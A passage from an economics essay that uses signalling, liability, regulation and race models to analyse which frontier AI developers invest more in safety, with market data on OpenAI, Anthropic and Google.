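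On these numbers, neither developer would pay to make its model safer. But the firms in the paper can't choose their quality, and Daughety and Reinganum suggest several reasons a firm might still want high quality. For example, buyers may eventually learn a product's true quality, or the same technology may help the firm sell other products.

The signal works here because the safe product costs more per unit. Daughety and Reinganum had shown the importance of this cost in *Product Safety* (1992), an early version of an article published in 1995. They modelled a monopolist that does research until it finds a product with an acceptable risk of injury, then sets a price for buyers who can't see that risk. A safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer compensation claims.

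If making a product safer adds more to production costs than it saves in compensation, the firm signals safety with a high price. Less safe products then earn more, and the firm may use research to find a cheaper and more dangerous design. If the saving in compensation is larger, the firm signals safety with a low price, because only a firm that expects few claims can afford to sell many units cheaply. It then uses research to make the product safer, but on average it stops sooner than it would if buyers could see the risk.

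If the two amounts are equal, buyers cannot infer safety from the price. This may be the most relevant case for AI. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions has a high one-time cost but adds little to the cost of each answer. Without liability, a safe and an unsafe model therefore cost about the same to run, and the developer of either can copy the other's price. Safeguards that check every answer raise the cost of each answer, so a high price could more plausibly signal that a developer uses them.

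### Why developers do not simply disclose

A developer with a safe model could also publish the evidence. Around 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this option should lead almost every firm to disclose its quality. Suppose an honest test scores models from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and buyers pay a price per unit equal to the score they expect. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect a score of 50, so developers with higher scores publish them. Buyers then conclude that the silent developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing.

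Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. If proving a score costs 10 per unit sold, a developer with a score of 20 would keep 20 − 10 = 10 after proving it. Buyers would pay a silent developer the same amount if they knew that all silent developers scored below 20. The developer at 20 therefore gains nothing from proof, and those below 20 stay silent. If proof costs 30 per unit, developers scoring below 60 stay silent.

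An audit's cost is largely fixed, so a developer that sells more pays less per unit. If the audit costs 30, a developer that sells one unit stays silent when its safety is below 60, while one that sells three units stays silent only when its safety is below 20. The output effect therefore applies to proving safety as well as producing it, which is another reason to expect the larger developer to have the higher verified share.

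Buyers also won't assume the worst when a developer says nothing if they think it may never have run the test. Some buyers don't draw that inference from silence in any case. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* includes a small group who always assume that a product is safe, and finds that their presence raises profits for both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose.

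Finally, the developer needs a test that outsiders trust. Daughety and Reinganum argue in *Communicating quality* that firms choose between disclosing their quality and signalling it. In the pricing example, the safe developer earns over 6 more when buyers can see safety directly, so it would pay up to that amount for a credible audit. If no such audit exists, it has to rely on its price or its reputation.

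### Certification and liability

An independent certificate would raise v. Suppose auditors raised the larger developer's verified share from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as the smaller one's. The larger developer would then improve safety by 2.71 and the smaller by 1.24, restoring the original ranking. The smaller developer would do slightly less research than before, because its rival's better model would take some of its customers. The smaller developer's profit after research costs would fall from 8.6 to 6.9. A developer that customers already trust may therefore oppose a certificate that its rival could also earn, even if the certificate would increase total safety research.

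Liability raises L, but it can also lower v, because customers who expect compensation for an accident have less reason to pay extra for a safer model. If buyers can see how safe a product is, the two effects cancel. In Daughety and Reinganum's monopoly model, the firm's profit when safety is visible depends on the total loss from an injury, regardless of how the law divides it. For the same reason, moving liability to the provider in Tsoy's model changed only the access fee.

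If safety is hidden, the division of liability matters, because the developer has to pay for accidents whether or not its customers anticipated them. If the verified shares are again 0.2 for the larger developer and 0.8 for the smaller, and both must compensate customers for half of all harm, the verified shares halve to 0.1 and 0.4, while L rises to 0.5 for both. The larger developer then improves safety by 1.83 and the smaller by 1.57. The larger one improves safety more once compensation covers about 40 percent of the harm.

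Experimental evidence also favours liability. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what treatment each buyer needed and buyers did not. Liability for inadequate treatment made the market much more efficient. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received had at best a minor effect, and letting sellers build a reputation did little. The market in the experiment is closer to car repair than to AI models, but the results suggest that holding sellers liable for failures can work better than giving buyers more information.

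Liability is weakest for the largest accidents. Daughety and Reinganum assume the firm can always pay, but an AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. If an accident does $1 trillion of harm and the developer has $100 billion, it bears at most a tenth of the loss. A larger developer with more assets would bear a larger share and so have more reason to prevent such accidents.

Legal limits on damages have a similar effect on L. In Daughety and Reinganum's model of competing firms, these limits can even increase low-quality firms' sales and profits, provided that buyers value the product highly and enough firms are high-quality. A larger uncompensated loss gives low-quality firms more reason to pass as high-quality ones. High-quality firms then raise their prices further to distinguish themselves, and more customers buy from low-quality firms.

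### Minimum standards and how they can backfire

A minimum standard reduces what a firm can save by cheating. In Shapiro's formula, raising the cost of producing the lowest permitted quality from 6 to 8 cuts the honest price from 30 to 20 when buyers discover the truth one time in a hundred. Buyers who want high quality pay less for it, but those who wanted the cheapest product lose out.

Firms may want such a standard themselves. In Daughety and Reinganum's monopoly model, a low price signals safety when liability is high enough. A safe firm must then cut its price further to distinguish itself if very dangerous products are possible. Before doing its research, the firm would therefore prefer a rule that excluded the most dangerous designs.

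But a weak standard can make products less safe if it applies only to companies further down the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue equal to the final level of safety.

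If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. If a law then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist will still find it barely worthwhile to do all the work. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to 0.005. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, even though the product already met the standard without the law.

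Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, there is a weak standard that backfires in this way. A standard at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot have this effect.

Standards for both firms can help everyone. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, final safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Without legal enforcement, the firms could not achieve this by promising to meet the same levels, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised.

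The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it cannot predict which of two would invest more in safety. It also assumes that revenue rises with true safety, which requires buyers to recognise it. The developer has less reason to contribute to safety that buyers can't see, even without regulation.

### Whether the extended model predicts anything

A defender of duopoly theory can accept all these arguments. The output effect still operates, and the model still gives a definite answer once someone supplies v and L. The larger developer does more safety research whenever

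(v₁ + L₁)·q₁ > (v₂ + L₂)·q₂

On this view, hidden safety doesn't break the model. It only shows that one can't predict the ranking from sales alone.

That reply is right about the algebra, but it makes the theory hard to test. If nobody has measured v and L, the model can fit either ranking. Greater customer trust could explain why the smaller developer spends more, and the output effect could explain why the larger one does.

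The model makes some predictions without exact measurements. In the running example, if v + L is above about 0.62 at the larger developer, that developer invests more even if the smaller one captures the full value of its improvements. The model also predicts how a single developer divides its research. The developer's sales are the same for every kind of research, so if costs are similar, it should do more of the work whose benefits customers notice or whose failures it must pay for. The product market alone would not easily explain a developer spending more on preventing rare disasters than on reducing invented references.

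Changes in the law offer another test. If a certificate or liability rule makes v + L more similar at the two developers, the split of research between them should move closer to the split of sales.

Predicting which of two developers invests more still requires knowing roughly how v + L compares between them. Reputation, audit costs and assets at risk are all reasons to expect a higher v + L at the larger developer, but a smaller one may have a charter or record that customers find more convincing. With net values of 12 and 8, a difference in v + L of about a factor of two is enough to change the prediction, and none of these theories is precise enough to rule out a difference that large.

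## The case that the race for the lead decides

The models so far describe firms that invest in a product and then sell it. On the race view, AI developers are mainly competing for position over time, because the first to build a far more capable AI could dominate the market for years. Safety work uses researchers and computers that could have sped up development, and a large enough disaster would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. The models so far leave out all three points. Most cover only one round of research and sales, and they assume that safety research costs only money and that each firm pays at most for harm from its own product.

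The race view rests on the size of the prize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety improvement would bring in $50 million from customers but delay the next model by a month. If that month lowers the developer's chance of winning a $100 billion market by one percentage point, the delay has an expected cost of $1 billion. Differences between developers in customer numbers or reputation matter little compared with a loss that large.

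### What lost time does to the ranking

A race model is one in which firms compete to reach a goal first and may trade safety for speed. The linear model becomes a rough race model if safety research costs time as well as money. Write Tᵢ for the race cost, the value that firm i loses in the race with each unit of safety research. The amount it chooses is then

sᵢ = [4(vᵢ + Lᵢ)·qᵢ / (4 − g²) − Tᵢ] / k

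The two invented developers have net values of 12 and 8. If both capture the full value of their improvements, they do 3.82 and 1.61 units of safety research without a race, and 2.54 and 0.34 units when the race cost is 2 for each. Both cut back by the same amount, so the larger developer now does more than seven times as much as the smaller one.

The smaller developer does more safety research than the larger one only if the race cost is at least 2.84 higher for the larger developer. If the race cost is 3 for the larger developer and zero for the smaller one, the larger does 1.70 units of research and the smaller does 1.82. A race can therefore eliminate much of the industry's safety research without changing which developer does more.

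Safety research can also help a developer in the race. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably can help its developer write code and run experiments faster, so the race gives the developer another reason to do the research. The race view applies best to safety work that only slows a developer down, such as long testing before a release.

### One decision and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early formal model of such a race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is its enmity towards that rival. Every team gets 0 in a disaster.

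Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the more capable team (the leader) is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower must choose a level below s − Δ to overtake it. The follower would then gain at most s − Δ, compared with s·(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The follower does no better by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

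If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The follower can threaten to win only by setting its safety level below the leader's by the whole lead, so the leader is safer. The output effect gives the same ranking, but in the race the leader is safer because it can take more care than the follower and still win.

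The two theories give different predictions for developers that are nearly level. In the linear model, two firms that each have a net value of 10 do 2.71 units of research each, while in the race model, two equal teams that know they are equal take no precautions.

More information makes this race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5. The chance of disaster is 25 percent if neither team knows even its own capability, 50 percent if each knows only its own, and 52 percent if each knows both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a clear reason to cut safety.

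The result depends heavily on what the loser gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or observe a moratorium. A country that races and wins has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the moratorium is completely safe. If winning brings no advantage over losing, each country does best to observe the moratorium, whatever the other does. If the loser gets nothing, a country facing a racing rival should race too, unless it would win more than 42.5 percent of the time without racing. Among companies, the race view is therefore weaker if a lead lasts only months and customers can switch to the next good model.

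Armstrong and his co-authors treat safety as a choice that uses no resources of its own. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) Spreading the industry's resources across more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. In large enough markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

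An invented example shows how that can be rational. The winner of the race is equally likely to succeed or cause a disaster. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and a disaster is worth −20 to everyone. If a rival is going to race, a firm that stays out expects −10. A firm that joins and has an even chance of winning expects −7.5, because the risk of disaster is the same but it might win the prize. Both firms would be better off if neither raced.

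Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms compete. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, extra resources may make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety. This suggests that the race reduces safety spending less in a well-funded duopoly than in a crowded market, but it doesn't show which of two unequally funded firms would spend more on safety.

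### Racing or pacing over time

A real race lasts for years, and developers can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to proposals to pace the frontier, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without intervention.

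In the model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed w between 0 and 1. The two capabilities and the threshold make up the state of the game, and in the equilibria described here, the firms' choices of speed depend only on that state.

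A disaster cannot happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold still risks a disaster until the threshold rises to its level, because its existing models remain dangerous.

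In slightly changed notation, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate γ with its rival's. Since α is larger than γ, both firms earn more when they advance together. Research costs nothing, so the only reasons to slow down are the danger of disaster and the rival's response.

If both firms are at the threshold and both slow from full speed to the threshold's speed, each gives up profit growth of (1 − w)(α − γ). If only one slows, it gives up (1 − w)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual risk does, which may be rising.

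In one example, α = 2, γ = 1 and w = 0.5, so the two losses are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

The middle range is the most troublesome because both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms would each earn 0.400 per unit of current profit if they paced forever and 0.345 if they raced forever. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then races again, but 0.3448 if it races from the start.

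In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may first race a little further above the threshold, but then it pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at the threshold's speed. The leader gives up its advantage in return for a permanently safer future. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever.

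The product-market model often predicts increasing dominance, but in this equilibrium a leader close enough to the threshold lets its lead disappear. The follower has a reason to hurry, because the leader would find waiting less attractive if the follower were slower.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm does.

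Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time before release, hidden from its rival. In the middle range, a firm keeps pacing because it expects its rival to respond to cheating by racing. If models stay hidden for longer, a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

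Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the other numbers stay the same, and one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. A firm that keeps pacing earns 0.400. A firm that cheats earns 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but 0.410 if the rival takes one unit of time to notice. Pacing therefore holds only if models stay hidden for less than about 0.61 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

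This is the opposite of the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to punish cheating. AI developers release several models a year and can change plans between releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic.

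However, Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, and neither firm can spend money to raise it. Their model therefore predicts how fast firms develop AI, not how much they spend on safety. A leader that pauses could move its researchers to safety work, but it could equally cut its budget. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of safety learning as given, and describes letting firms choose their safety investment as a natural extension.

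### How much the contest adds

Developers may race because they want to win, or because each ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research, with another 5 percent going to safety and the rest to customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ends the game for all of them.

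Gan's illustrative calibration assumes that three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are scenario assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the speed that gives 18 months. Under these assumptions, the model gives a period of 69 months and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe if a common rule sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff.

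Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent makes up for the delay in profits. A racing lab requires 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points make up for the delay in profits, 0.5 arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and about 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

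This seems to show that the contest matters far more than the shared hazard, but the two reinforce each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. The claim that the race for the lead decides how fast labs go is therefore best supported when the danger is greatest.

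With two racing labs instead of three, the period lasts 27.7 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Two labs race less hard in this model because each counts half the hazard it adds and has only one rival to take the prize from.

A careful developer may also influence its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's three-lab case, when one lab cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. More generally, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is not. Gan's formula implies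 that with only two labs the rival always slows down a little, so one developer's restraint should work better in a duopoly than in a larger market.

Gan also finds that extra safety work can make labs race faster. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. In the model, the White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race because it covers safety controls but not speed.

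Spillovers weakened the private return on research in the product market, but they are more useful in the race for the lead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

In Gan's model, the labs are identical, they cannot choose how much to spend on safety, and their payoff doesn't include income from customers. Neither this model nor the product-market models include both the race and the product market, so none of them can show which has more influence on a real developer.

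### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Online volunteers played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

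Unsafe choices built up a risk that applied only to the winner, or to both players if they tied. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

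The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also made more unsafe choices, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is fragile. The effect was just significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). It also applied to rounds after both players had chosen safe development, and largely disappeared or even reversed after a player's own unsafe choice.

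On average, winners had made more unsafe choices than losers. This is compatible with the finding about being behind, since unsafe development is faster and players who use it more tend to finish ahead. But it challenges the expectation that the leading developer will be the safer one. A developer may be ahead because it took fewer precautions earlier, even if it becomes more careful once it has a lead.

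The experiment tests only part of the race view. All participants faced the same competition, so the results can't show that competition made them less safe. Each player risked only a private loss, not a shared disaster, and players couldn't do research that was both safer and more useful. Fernández Domingos and Han found the main patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm those patterns.

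Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models did not respond consistently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt gave it the personality of a keen gambler, it did so 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

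Pham and colleagues also tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game itself. It stated the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. If other models have the same weakness, their choices reflect the wording of the prompt more than any strategy. The repetition therefore adds little evidence that falling behind makes developers less safe.

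### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Developers' policies are more direct evidence that they take rivals into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original scaling policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following on its own.

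Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is close to the race view, though the policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement also gave reasons for the change that didn't involve rivals: it was often unclear whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. The change was also less sudden than it may seem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its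 writer's personal views, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

The new policy includes commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which each firm holds back as long as its rival does. It also has the same weakness, because Anthropic has to be able to see what its rivals are doing.

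OpenAI made its safeguards conditional earlier. The April 15 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

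One developer's safety policy can also influence its rivals' policies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which fits the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic also found that it could introduce one demanding set of safeguards, against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, alone and at reasonable cost. Competition did not prevent that work, but Anthropic expects stricter safeguards to be harder to adopt alone.

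Under these policies, both a developer known for caution and its main rival make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. The policies mostly concern rare and extreme dangers, where customers pay little for safety and delay is likely to hurt a developer most. Neither policy commits the company to cutting research on reliability or instruction following if a rival is careless, and the race gives the company little reason to cut it, because that research also makes its models more competitive.

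## Whether the market for frontier models resembles either duopoly

The product-market arguments are based on the assumption that two developers compete in either quantities or prices. The real market has at least three strong developers, dozens of cheap alternatives and large customers who negotiate their own contracts. The theory is useful here only if its predictions still hold under those conditions.

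### OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair

OpenAI and Anthropic are the natural pair to study because both make money mainly by selling access to their own AI models. The table compares their results for the third quarter of 2026, using figures from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
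| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

A year earlier, OpenAI had the higher revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and OpenAI's was roughly $3.5 billion. Anthropic moved ahead only in the second quarter of 2026. In 2025, the output effect would have predicted that OpenAI invests more in safety-relevant research, and now it predicts that Anthropic does. Anthropic is also better known for caution, so the arguments from size and from trust currently predict the same result, and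 finding that Anthropic spends more would not show which argument is right.

Revenue is also only one measure of size. If buyers pay a fixed percentage more for a safer model, the developer with more revenue gains more from safety research. If they pay a fixed amount more per request, the developer that handles more requests gains more, and that may well be OpenAI. It has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers, according to a Chinese summary of an interview with its finance chief, Sarah Friar (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*).

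The two companies compete hard for programmers and large firms but much less for consumers. Friar said half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses and half from consumers. At Anthropic, customers who spent at least $100,000 in the year to September provided 74 percent of revenue, and the five largest provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. If the 74 percent also held in the third quarter, those customers paid Anthropic about $12.5 billion, compared with about $5 billion from all of OpenAI's business customers.

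### Google and the others

Google is too large to leave out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer could use at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its figures for Google and Meta are rough because both companies also use their chips for advertising and other services.

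| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | at least 1 |
| Meta's AI lab | perhaps 1 |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic follows a similar pattern. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's bill in 2025 was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending has grown quickly since then. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI cites forecasts that the two companies will have about the same data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

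Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. Based on their shares of the computing power in the table, the five developers score about 2,300, which is between the scores for four and five equal firms. By this measure, the frontier is an oligopoly that is not especially concentrated.

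Concentration looks higher within particular uses. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that AI developers charge for. Across all uses in 2025, the largest AI developer usually had between 25 and 50 percent of tokens and the second largest between 15 and 30 percent. Within programming, health or marketing, the concentration index was between 3,000 and 5,000, which corresponds to two or three equal firms. In translation it approached 8,000, about the level of a market with two firms, one of which has 89 percent.

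The market for one kind of task can look like a duopoly, but the two firms are not always OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and by December Google's models led in just over half of the categories. The lead also changes quickly, and none of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February. OpenRouter's customers are mostly small software firms, and its figures leave out ChatGPT and direct contracts, so they understate OpenAI's importance. The figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly buyers switch models than of which developer is largest.

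### Capacity first, prices second

Developers publish prices, which suggests Bertrand competition, but they also decide years ahead how much computing power to reserve, which suggests Cournot. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983), David Kreps and José Scheinkman model two firms with identical products that first build capacity and then set prices. The result is the same as if the firms had simply chosen quantities.

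In a hypothetical market, buyers would take 13 units if the service were free, and one unit fewer for each increase of 1 in the price. Capacity costs 4 per unit to build and nothing to run. In the Cournot solution, each firm builds 3 units and the price is 7.

Suppose the firms set prices after each has built those 3 units of capacity. At a price of 7, both sell all they can produce. A firm that charges less attracts customers it can't serve, and a firm that charges 8 sells only 2 units and earns 16 instead of 21, so neither firm gains by changing its price. When deciding how much to build, both firms know that an extra unit will lower the price of all the others, just as Cournot firms do.

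Bertrand competition returns if demand turns out to be lower than expected after the firms have built their capacity. Suppose each firm has its 3 units, but buyers would take only 8 at a price of zero instead of 13. Both firms now sell all their units at a price of 2. A firm could do better by charging 2.50 to the customers its rival can't serve, but the rival would then raise its own price to just below 2.50 and the undercutting would start again, so no price is stable. In this example, the instability begins once demand at a price of zero falls below 9 units. If it falls to 3, either firm could serve everyone, and the price drops to the running cost, which is zero.

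The theorem also depends on an assumption about which buyers get the cheaper firm's limited supply. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that the buyers who value the product most buy first. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that under other plausible rules the outcome tends to be more competitive than Cournot.

### Are compute contracts a commitment?

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. About $213.8 billion, or 24 percent, is in arrangements that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met, but most of the rest is difficult to cancel.

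The Kreps and Scheinkman result also holds only if firms find it hard to add capacity at the last minute. Suppose a firm in the example could rent extra capacity at short notice for 5 per unit. It could then charge slightly less than 7, take its rival's customers and make a profit on them. If short-notice capacity cost 8, serving those customers would lose money and the Cournot price would hold.

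Anthropic's third quarter falls somewhere between those cases. It used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, and Rijo quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The higher price supports the Cournot reading. But Anthropic bought the capacity anyway, so its long-term contracts did not strictly limit how much computing it could use. Economists would call this a rising unit cost, which usually leads to competition somewhere between Cournot and Bertrand.

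Contracts for chips commit an AI developer to a level of output less firmly than a factory would. They fix the number of chips fairly well, but the developer can move chips from research to serving customers, and it can serve more customers with the same chips by making its model more efficient.

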